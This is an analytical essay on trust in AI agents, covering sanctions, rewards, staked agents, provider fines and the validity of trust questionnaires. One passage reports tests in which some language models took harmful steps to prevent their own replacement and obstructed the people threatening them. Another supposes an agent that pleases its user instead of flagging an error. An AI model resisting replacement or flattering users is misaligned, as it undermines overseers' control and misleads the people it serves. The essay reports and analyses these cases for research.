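One argument for exempting machines from sanctions is that they have nothing to lose. Xu says agents have no drive to prosper, and researchers who study teams of people and machines have said that machines have no drive to survive. If so, taking $450 from an agent would take nothing it values. But deterrence requires only that a penalty change what the trustee does, and a machine can respond to a penalty without suffering from it. For example, a route-planning program that counts a $10 toll will take the free road when it is nearly as fast. The argument therefore holds for a machine whose behaviour doesn't depend on penalties, such as an autopilot that holds an altitude, but not for a program that minimises a cost function in which someone has included the penalty. Including the penalty is a way of steering the program, so it is also a form of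 control.

A related argument holds that machines neither foresee nor fear a penalty. Foresight is enough for deterrence, since a human travel agent who multiplies the fine by his chance of being caught can be deterred without being afraid. A conventional autopilot cannot foresee a penalty. An agent built on a language model can read a rule and accurately describe what will happen to anyone who breaks it, which is some of what foresight involves, but it may still not act on that description.

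Andras and colleagues consider guilt as a substitute for fear. In a game-theory model, individuals who punish themselves out of guilt help cooperation spread in a self-interested population. An AI system could in principle express guilt by apologising after a mistake, though theory suggests this works only if the apology costs the system's producer money. Andras and colleagues add that, for now, any appearance of emotion in a machine deceives its users. Without that deception, only the producer's payment remains, which is an ordinary financial penalty on a company.

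Another possible reason is that the user has no way to punish or reward the machine. Wagner and colleagues studied emergencies in which a robot offers to guide a person out, with more than 2,168 participants over four years. An evacuee can follow the robot or ignore it, but she can't control it or offer it a reward. In everyday use, people have more power because they can stop using a product, leave a bad review or switch to a competitor. Andras and colleagues list reputation and a choice of partners among the mechanisms that can support social trust.

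When a user stops using an AI agent, the provider loses a customer, but the agent goes on booking flights for everyone else as before. Quitting mainly limits the user's own exposure. Similarly, pilots and plant operators who have to use automation they distrust may "creatively disable" it, according to Lewis and colleagues. This protects them but doesn't change how the machine behaves when someone turns it back on.

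People also seem to care less about their own reputation when they work with a machine. Lewis and colleagues describe experiments in which participants were more likely to keep control of a task when they thought a human partner considered them trustworthy. When the partner was automated, only their confidence in their own performance affected this choice. Participants apparently saw no reputation to protect with a machine, and many informal sanctions between people depend on both sides having a reputation.

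The remaining argument is that compliance under threat isn't trust, as Mayer and colleagues hold. Even if this is right, it applies equally to people, so it can't explain why models of trust in machines in particular should leave out sanctions.

The argument relies on the last clause of the 1995 definition, which concerns monitoring and control. Razin and Feigh report that later definitions in research on robots often drop this clause. Without it, a person who would rely on a robot only because of some penalty can count as trusting it. Razin and Feigh also cite Castelfranchi and Falcone, who accept that trust in a strict sense is opposed to control but describe a broader trust that includes confidence in laws and contracts. Control adds to trust in this broader sense.

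Some models of trust in machines use the broader sense. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of how AI agents can give their users assurance, divides a person's trust into three categories. One is *institution-based trust*, the belief that existing regulations favour a good result. Regulations usually carry penalties, so this model includes sanctions through the law without assuming that anyone could threaten the agent.

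In earlier work, Razin and Feigh found that drivers judged human-driven and self-driving cars differently on performance but expected both to obey the same laws and social norms on the road. Drivers could expect this of a self-driving car without believing that it fears punishment. They may have assumed that its manufacturer programmed it to keep to the speed limit, perhaps because the manufacturer worries about the law.

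A model of trust in an autopilot or a factory controller loses little by leaving out punishment and reward, because the machine has no temptation for a penalty to offset and cannot take a threat into account. The case for leaving them out is less clear with AI agents, which can read a threat and choose among many courses of action.

### Reward in training and reward in use

Developers say they train AI systems with rewards. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that a scoring procedure gives to a system's output. An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal parameters so that outputs with high scores become more likely. For example, the provider of an AI travel agent might score a practice booking 1 if the dates are right and 0 if they are wrong. After many thousands of rounds, the agent gets more dates right. The word "reward" can make it sound as if incentives were already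 central to how AI agents behave.

The user meets the agent after this has happened. If she types that she will pay it $20 for a good booking, the agent processes her promise as a few more words of input. Neither the promise nor the money, if she finds a way to pay it, adjusts the agent's parameters.

An incentive works through the trustee's expectations. A human travel agent looks after his client because he expects a bonus, and he may stop if she withdraws it. A training reward can work on a system that expects nothing, because it changes what the system tends to do, and the change remains after the rewards stop. A user who trusts an agent because its provider trained it well is therefore relying on evidence about its performance and process rather than on an incentive she offers.

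The difference is less sharp when a product learns from its users. Schwartz and colleagues recommend that agents remember corrections, and that an agent that has made a mistake should offer a way to avoid repeating it. If a user marks a booking as wrong and the agent stores the correction, she has changed its later behaviour. The correction is still a kind of control, because it works even if the agent never anticipated it. It would become an incentive if the agent acted to get a better mark. That might not help the user, since the agent could try to please her when it should tell her that her dates clash.

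### Threats, tips and replacement

Chatbot users have long advised each other to offer a tip or make a threat to get better answers. In 2025, Meincke and colleagues tested this advice on several language models, using two sets of difficult exam-style questions. Neither threats nor tips generally affected overall accuracy significantly. Some wordings raised or lowered accuracy on particular questions, but nobody could have predicted which questions they would help.

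This is good evidence against the advice, but weaker evidence about deterrence. The questions tested whether a model could find the right answer, and a reward can't supply knowledge the trustee lacks. A student who is already trying her hardest in a physics exam won't do better because someone offers her $20. A test of deterrence would need an agent with something to gain from behaving badly. Researchers could instruct a travel agent program to maximise commissions, tell some copies that an auditor will fine them for overcharging, and compare the fares the copies choose.

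Other tests suggest that some models do act on what will happen to them. In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic reported on simulated workplaces in which models from several companies came across plans to replace them, and some of the models took harmful steps to prevent it. These results weaken the argument that machines can't take penalties into account, because they show that a threat can influence an agent's conduct. They don't show that any model was afraid, since the situations were artificial and a model might behave this way because its training data contained many stories in which a threatened character fights back.

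These tests are not a reason to threaten AI agents, however. A penalty secures good conduct only if good conduct is the trustee's best way to avoid the penalty. The threatened models also had a chance to obstruct the people threatening them, and some took it. Gambetta's dictator has the same problem with ministers who obey him out of fear.

### Agents that post a stake

Xu wants to make penalties effective by giving AI agents something to lose. Each agent would have a digital wallet and a permanent identity on a *blockchain*, a shared record that no single participant controls. Agents would deal with each other through *smart contracts*, programs on the blockchain that carry out agreements automatically. An agent that hires another would deposit the payment with the program, which would release it once the second agent submitted proof that it had done the work. Xu says the agents then don't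 have to trust each other, only the program and the system that runs it. Under the 1995 definition, this arrangement is a form of control.

New agents would have no money to put up as collateral. Xu therefore proposes *reputation capital*, a score that reflects whether an agent completed its past tasks on time, did them well and followed the rules. Each type of task would have a separate score, so a good record in checking computer code would not count towards writing stories. An agent could pledge its score as collateral, and the score would be damaged if the agent defaulted.

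But Xu also claims that agents have no drive to prosper, so it isn't clear why losing their reputation should deter them. One answer is that their owners would care. Another is that reputation scores could improve the market without deterring any agent. Suppose 80 of every 100 travel agent programs book correctly 95% of the time, and the other 20 do so only 60% of the time. A user who picks one at random has an 88% chance of a good booking. With $50 to gain and $500 to lose, she would lose $16 on average. If poor scores drive the 20 bad programs out of business, her chance rises to 95% and she gains $22.50 on average, although no program has changed its behaviour.

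The effect of a financial stake also depends on who gets the money. Take the same user with an 88% chance of a good booking, and suppose the agent has deposited $300 that it forfeits if it books the wrong flight. If she gets the $300, a bad booking costs her only $200, and she comes out $20 ahead on average (0.88 × 50 − 0.12 × 200). This refund helps her even if the agent is wholly indifferent to losing the deposit. If the money goes to somebody else as a fine, she still loses the full $500 on a bad booking, and she still expects to lose $16 per booking unless the stake makes the agent more careful.

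Even a stake that pays the user covers only what the program can check. It could compare the date on a ticket with the date she asked for, but it would have trouble deciding whether a five-hour wait in Frankfurt was a sensible way to save $30. Xu would also let an agent create its own identity as soon as it starts running, without a government or sponsor. An owner whose agent had ruined its reputation could then launch the same software under a new identity, unless newcomers had to put up something valuable before anyone would deal with them. Xu describes a design for this market but doesn't report a trial of it.

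### Penalties for the provider

Most of the arguments for leaving sanctions out don't apply to the company that supplies an agent. It has money to lose, it employs lawyers to foresee penalties, and it may be tempted to save on testing. Users also often place their trust in the company. Andras and colleagues point out that a car buyer can trust the firm instead of each worker who made a part. Razin and Feigh describe a *structural trust* that extends to the company that sells a robot, the engineers who designed it and the laws that regulate them.

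A penalty on the provider can improve even an agent that can't respond to threats. Suppose a travel agent program gets 5% of its bookings wrong, and the law makes the provider refund $500 for each error. Errors then cost the provider an average of $25 per booking. If an extra check of the dates costs $2 per booking and halves the errors, it saves the provider $12.50 per booking in refunds, so the provider has good reason to add it. The chance of a good booking rises from 95% to 97.5%. The agent improves because the provider changed its design, without the agent foreseeing or fearing the penalty. Threatening the agent itself might have discouraged it from cheating, but could hardly have made it better at reading dates.

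The European Union now has penalties of this kind for companies that provide *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these providers under the EU's AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

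These fines protect the travel agent's user only indirectly. They enforce duties such as documenting a model, respecting copyright and, for the most powerful models, assessing and reducing serious risks. Booking one ticket for the wrong week wouldn't breach any of these duties. The company that sells her the agent may not be the one that provides the underlying model, and fining either one would not get her $500 back. The fines give her some reason to expect a better-documented and better-tested model, but she would need consumer law or a refund policy to protect her from a particular mistake.

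Fining a company may also fail to satisfy people who want to see someone punished. In 2016 the legal scholar John Danaher described a *retribution gap* that he expected to grow as robots did more. When someone is harmed, people look for a wrongdoer who deserves blame, but a robot is not a suitable target and its makers may have done nothing blameworthy. Danaher thinks this gap is harder to close than a gap in legal liability, because the law can name someone to pay, whereas retribution requires someone who deserves to suffer.

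The retribution gap can exist even when deterrence is effective. A rule that makes the provider refund every bad booking gives it a reason to reduce errors, whether or not anyone at the company was at fault. The user might get her $500 back and still be angry, particularly if she saw the agent as an assistant that had let her down. If such public anger led a regulator to fine the provider for an error that no reasonable test would have caught, the provider would have nothing to fix, and perhaps a reason to stop selling the agent.

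## Do studies of trust in AI measure willingness to be vulnerable?

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. If a questionnaire mainly records how well people think a system works, a study can report higher "trust" even if participants are no more willing to risk anything on the system.

### What a valid measure needs

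A measure is *valid* if it measures what researchers intend it to measure. A valid measure of willingness to be vulnerable requires participants who have something to lose. Someone who watches a video of an AI travel agent booking a stranger's flight can form an opinion of the agent, but she loses nothing if the booking is bad. The outcome also has to be uncertain, or participants would have no risk to accept.

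To measure trust, a study must also give participants a real choice. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) gives the example of a patient who follows a doctor's advice because he has no other option, which doesn't show that he trusts the doctor. Another patient may trust her doctor but not follow the advice because she can't afford the treatment, so judging trust only by whether patients follow advice would misclassify both of them.

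Finally, the questions have to be about accepting a possible loss. A researcher who asks a user whether an agent is accurate learns her opinion of it, but he can learn something about her willingness to be vulnerable by asking whether she would let the agent buy a non-refundable ticket she hasn't seen. Her opinion of the agent may not match that willingness. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, who gave people information about a computer system that offered expert advice. The information helped users judge how reliable the system was, but it had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

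### Scales built on the 1995 definition

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman developed a four-item questionnaire that measures willingness to be vulnerable directly. In a version about top management, two of the items are whether an employee would be willing to let the managers have complete control over her future in the company, and whether she would be comfortable giving them a problem critical to her if she couldn't monitor what they did. She can hardly agree with either without accepting that the managers could harm her.

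For some items, agreement counts against trust. One is that the employee wishes she had a good way to keep an eye on the managers. This item fits the 1995 definition less well, because a person may want to check on someone she trusts, like the shop owner who counts every cashier's till.

Researchers also want a questionnaire to be *reliable*, meaning that it gives consistent results. They usually report Cronbach's alpha, which shows how far people's answers to the different items agree. If all the items vary equally, alpha is

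α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Razin and Feigh recommend an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental questionnaire and above 0.8 for an established one. The four-item scale has produced alphas of 0.82, 0.62, 0.59 and 0.60, and a seven-item version reached 0.84. Only the first and last of these meet the usual standard.

The low values have a reasonable defence. Alpha rises with the number of items, even if the items agree no better. With four items, an alpha of 0.60 implies an average correlation of about 0.27. Seven items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of about 0.72, which is high enough for an experimental scale. Razin and Feigh also note that mixing positive and negative wording tends to lower alpha. They recommend average correlations between 0.15 and 0.50, because higher ones suggest that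 the items repeat much the same question. A correlation of 0.27 is well within that range.

Low reliability does add noise. Suppose the true correlation between people's willingness to be vulnerable to an agent and the amount they let it spend is 0.50. With a reliability of 0.60, a researcher would observe a correlation of only about 0.39 (0.50 × √0.60), even if she measured spending perfectly. She could miss a real effect, but random noise is unlikely to make her find a false one. The defence doesn't explain why reliability was 0.82 in one case and about 0.60 in others, since all of them used the same four items.

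A high Cronbach's alpha doesn't show that a scale measures willingness to be vulnerable. Five differently worded questions about an agent's accuracy would probably have a high alpha, even though none of them would be about vulnerability.

### What the common questionnaires ask

Razin and Feigh found 62 different questionnaires in 173 experimental works on trust in automation, robots and computers. A third of the works used questions the researchers developed themselves, and about one in eight used a single question. For 24% of the questionnaires, nobody had reported any test of reliability or validity, and for another 24%, researchers had reported only Cronbach's alpha.

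Despite this variety, Razin and Feigh argue that the better-tested questionnaires are converging on ten factors, which different fields call by different names. They pooled the relationships earlier studies had found between such factors and built a single causal chain from them. Factors near the end of the chain count as parts of trust, and earlier ones count as its causes. Razin and Feigh admit that this distinction isn't sharp and may be of limited use. But the 1995 model depends on it, because that model treats a trustee's perceived ability as a cause of trust rather than trust itself. Questionnaires could also converge while all leaving out willingness to be vulnerable.

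The most common questionnaire in their sample is the *Trust between People and Automation* scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. About 22% of the works used it. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"), and researchers who study AI often replace "the system" with "the AI". The table sorts two of these statements and some items from other studies by what they appear to measure.

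| Item | Where it comes from | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to let top management have complete control over one's future in the company | Scale built on the 1995 definition | Trust |
| "I am confident in the AI" | Jian's scale, adapted | Confidence, as an expectation of good performance |
| "The artificial intelligence is dependable" | Jian's scale, adapted | Perceived trustworthiness (ability) |
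| "Apathetic – Empathetic" | A 2024 scale for AI agents | Perceived trustworthiness (benevolence) |
| "I could control how the tasks were done" | Hennekeuser and colleagues' chatbot experiment | Perceived control |

Only the first item is about accepting vulnerability. The second is ambiguous, since some people use "confident" to mean that they would risk something on the AI. None of the items could identify confidence in Luhmann's sense, because asking people about failure can make them consider it when they otherwise wouldn't have.

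*Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (Sheridan, 2019) illustrates how easily trust and trustworthiness get mixed together. It lists seven attributes that researchers could measure objectively. Five describe the machine, including its reliability and how well users can understand it. Sheridan assigns the other two, familiarity and dependence, to the user's trust, but neither is a willingness to be vulnerable. An employee whose company requires her to make bookings through an AI agent may know the agent well and depend on it completely, yet still expect it to let her down.

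### Testing the most popular questionnaire

Scharowski and colleagues tested Jian's scale on AI with 1,485 adults in the United States. Each participant watched two staged videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and badly in the other. In the videos of bad performance, the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants filled in the scale after each video.

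Jian and her co-authors treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because the two correlated at about −0.95 in their data. Scharowski and colleagues found a weaker correlation, −0.70, and a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better, so they advise researchers to report a score for each. A person who has never used a chatbot might score low on both because she has no basis for either. A single score could make her look like someone mildly disappointed in it.

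The case for two factors is not conclusive. On one measure of misfit, the two-factor model scored 0.103, better than the single-factor model's 0.157 but well above the limit of 0.06 that Scharowski and colleagues had set. All five distrust statements are also worded negatively, so the second factor may partly reflect how people respond to negative wording. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, and Razin and Feigh advise caution about any factor that rests only on a split between positive and negative statements.

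As expected, participants gave the AI higher trust scores when it performed well.

| Video | Average trust (1–7) | Average distrust (1–7) | Average risk rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 | 8 |
| Bad chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 | 46 |
| Good car | 4.10 | 2.90 | 39 |
| Bad car | 2.06 | 4.95 | 89 |

Scharowski and colleagues take the difference in trust scores between good and bad AI as evidence that the scale is valid. The difference shows that scores depend on the AI's performance, but so would scores on a scale of perceived trustworthiness. The risk ratings don't show whether the scale measures willingness to be vulnerable, because they describe the danger to people in the video. No participant rode in the car or crossed the road in front of it. A stronger test would be to let people who think equally well of an AI system risk their own money on it, and check whether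 those with higher trust scores risk more.

### Adjectives for an AI agent

Shang, Hsieh and Shah (*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, 2024) developed a questionnaire specifically for AI agents. Participants rate an agent on scales between opposite adjectives, such as "Incompetent – Competent". Some scales measure cognitive trust and others affective, or emotional, trust.

Shang and colleagues started with 33 pairs and analysed answers from 151 people who had read short descriptions of human and AI agents in settings such as medical diagnosis and tutoring. They dropped six pairs that didn't belong clearly enough to one factor, which left 18 cognitive and 9 affective pairs. The dropped pairs included "Malicious – Benevolent" and "Harmful – Well-intentioned". These are arguably the closest to the question of whether the agent would hurt someone who relied on it, so dropping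 them, though statistically sensible, made the questionnaire less relevant to vulnerability.

Shang and colleagues then tested the scale on conversations generated with ChatGPT. In one test, 44 people read two AI assistants' replies to a user who felt lonely. The warmer assistant scored 0.95 points higher on affective trust, but also 0.80 points higher on cognitive trust, although they had meant to vary only its warmth. A test of how well the two-factor model fits seems to have included all 33 original pairs instead of the final 27, since its 494 degrees of freedom match a model with 33 pairs.

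In another test, 168 people read conversations about a Wi-Fi problem and a personal conflict, in which the assistant seemed more or less competent and more or less caring. More caring replies considerably raised the trust people reported in answer to a general question when the assistant seemed less competent, but hardly changed it when the assistant seemed more competent. A friendly tone might therefore make a poor travel agent program seem more trustworthy than it is. But the participants only read conversations, so the experiment can't show whether warmth would make anyone risk $500.

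The last column helps to compare these questionnaires with the scale built on the 1995 definition. It gives the average correlation between each questionnaire's items, estimated from its alpha.

| Scale | Items | Alpha | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to be vulnerable, three lower results | 4 | 0.59–0.62 | 0.26–0.29 |
| Willingness to be vulnerable, highest result | 4 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
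| Willingness to be vulnerable, longer version | 7 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Jian's scale, distrust | 5 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Jian's scale, trust | 7 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Shang and colleagues, affective trust | 9 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Shang and colleagues, cognitive trust | 18 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The last four scales exceed the limit of 0.50 that Razin and Feigh recommend for the average correlation between items. This is probably because the items repeat each other, since someone who calls an agent "reliable" is unlikely to call it "undependable". Letting managers control one's future and giving them an urgent problem are different risks, so people have more reason to answer those items differently. A researcher who chose the questionnaire with the highest alpha would measure opinions of the agent very precisely but learn little about willingness to be vulnerable.

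### Do experiments put anything at stake?

Vereschak and colleagues reviewed 83 papers from 2005 to early 2021 that reported experiments on trust in AI systems that help people make decisions. Only 22 of the papers defined trust. They used 11 definitions, three of which mention vulnerability, although one of these, Lee and See's, was the most popular. Another common definition treats trust as the extent to which a user is confident in a system's recommendations and willing to act on them. This includes willingness but doesn't require vulnerability, because a person can act on a recommendation when she has nothing to lose.

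A study can define trust as willingness to be vulnerable without putting anything at stake for its participants. Vereschak and colleagues conclude that the experiments and measures they reviewed didn't fully include vulnerability, positive expectations and the idea that trust is an attitude, so some of the studies may have measured something other than trust. They advise researchers to make sure that participants have something at stake, but leave open how far imaginary losses can replace real ones. That question matters because ethics committees are unlikely to let an AI agent lose, for example, $500 of a participant's own money.

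More recent studies vary widely on this point. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 people in South Korea about an AI system each had used. People who thought their system was more accurate reported more trust in it, and those who thought their trust matched the system's performance reported relying on it more. Rehman notes that these are associations between people's perceptions. Reliance was also self-reported, and Rehman did not check whether the systems deserved their users' trust. The table compares this survey with four studies from 2025 and 2026 discussed earlier.

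| Study | What participants could lose | Could they decline to rely on the AI? | Measure of trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehman | Nothing during the survey | They made no decision | Ratings of a familiar system |
| *When Interfaces "Act for You"* | No money | They could undo what it did | Trust rating |
| Pochampally and colleagues | The chance to change an email before the agent sent it | No, the tasks required the agent | Trust rating |
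| Biswas and colleagues | Part of a bonus of up to £3 | Yes | Expected accuracy, and whether they delegated |
| *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* | Points worth real money | Yes, they chose how many points to send | Number of points sent |

The last study comes closest to measuring willingness to be vulnerable. Participants could lose real money, didn't know what the AI would return and could limit how much they risked. But a person who enjoys gambling may send more points than a cautious person who expects the same return. Bohnet and Zeckhauser addressed this problem by comparing how people played a game with another person and how they bet on a draw of marbles. The AI in the points game also didn't do a job for anyone. The agent that sent students' emails did, but the students had no choice about using it.

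### Why following advice is weak evidence of trust

Many experimenters record whether people follow an AI system's advice, because they can observe this directly. This measure can overstate reliance, since people may have made the same choice without the advice. Suppose an agent recommends one of two hotels for each of 100 trips, and the user books its choice 85 times. If she would have picked the same hotel 80 times without its help, the advice changed only 5 of her decisions. She followed the agent in a quarter of the 20 cases where its recommendation differed from her own choice.

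To see this difference, a researcher has to know what the user would have chosen alone. Vereschak and colleagues found that 46 studies showed participants a recommendation and let them accept or reject it. In 14 others, participants made their own choice first, saw the recommendation and could then change their minds. This lets researchers count how often people switch, but few AI products ask users to choose first. None of the seven studies in the review that used a working prototype asked them to either.

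Switching isn't clear evidence of trust either. The user may switch because she knows nothing about the city, is in a hurry or can cancel the hotel for free. She may also trust the agent but ignore its advice because a friend has recommended another hotel. Vereschak and colleagues therefore suggest calling such behaviour "trust-related".

More detailed records of behaviour have the same problem. Dechant, Poeller and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, asked 146 people to judge whether tweets were offensive, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. After each tweet, participants rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in their own decision. Those who reported more trust decided faster and moved the mouse along a shorter path, but those who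 reported more confidence in themselves did much the same. Neither rating explained much of the variation in mouse movements. A quick click on the AI's suggestion could therefore mean that someone trusts the AI or that she is confident in her own decision.

### An experiment that could separate them

A better experiment would make participants risk money on an agent and vary the other reasons they might have for relying on it. Suppose researchers give each participant $30 and show her 20 practice bookings by an AI travel agent, 17 of them correct. She then decides whether to let it make another booking. A correct booking earns her $2 and a wrong one costs her $10. If she declines, she keeps her $30 and the booking doesn't happen, so her confidence in her own booking skills doesn't affect the choice. At the agent's 85% success rate in practice, she would gain 20 cents on average by accepting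 (0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 10), so the decision should be close.

Before this booking, the researchers randomly and separately vary three conditions, which produces eight groups. Half of the participants are reminded just before they choose that a wrong booking will cost them $10, which everyone has already read in the instructions. Everyone sees the ticket, but only half can then cancel it. For half, the company that supplies the agent has to pay a $10 fine for a wrong booking. The fine goes to a charity, so it doesn't reduce the participant's loss.

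For the final booking, all participants see the reminder, nobody can cancel and there is no fine. Each participant estimates the chance that the agent will book correctly, and rates how far she thinks she could stop the agent or undo the booking. She then states the largest loss, up to $20, that she would accept for another chance to earn $2. A computer draws an amount at random. If the amount is no higher than her limit, the agent makes the booking with that amount at stake. As in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment, she gains nothing by misstating her limit, so it should show how willing she is to be vulnerable to the agent.

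She also sets a limit for a draw of marbles whose chance of success equals her estimate for the agent. If she accepts a possible loss of $10 on the marbles but only $8 on the agent, a general dislike of risk can't explain the difference. She may fear betrayal, or she may be unsure of her estimate.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Fewer people use the agent when they see the reminder | Some of the others relied on it without thinking about the risk, which is confidence in Luhmann's sense |
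| More people use it when they can cancel, but they set the same final limits as the others | Control reduced their exposure without increasing their trust |
| More people use it when the company faces a fine, but they set the same final limits as the others | They relied on the company's incentive |
| People with the same estimate of the agent set different final limits, even after allowing for their limits on the marbles | They differ in willingness to be vulnerable to the agent, not only in what they expect from it |

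The experiment would need many more participants than most studies have had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in use from 60% to 70%, the researchers would need about 350 people with a cancel button and 350 without one. Half of the studies that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed had 48 participants or fewer. But the researchers could use the same 700 people for all three comparisons, because they would vary the conditions independently.

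The reminder might also make mistakes seem more likely, so a drop in use wouldn't prove that people had overlooked the risk before. People may also risk $10 they were just given by researchers more readily than $500 of their own. Researchers could check this by asking people who already use AI travel agents to share the spending limits they set. A user who raises her limit from $100 to $300 has accepted more exposure, but perhaps only because her next flight costs more.
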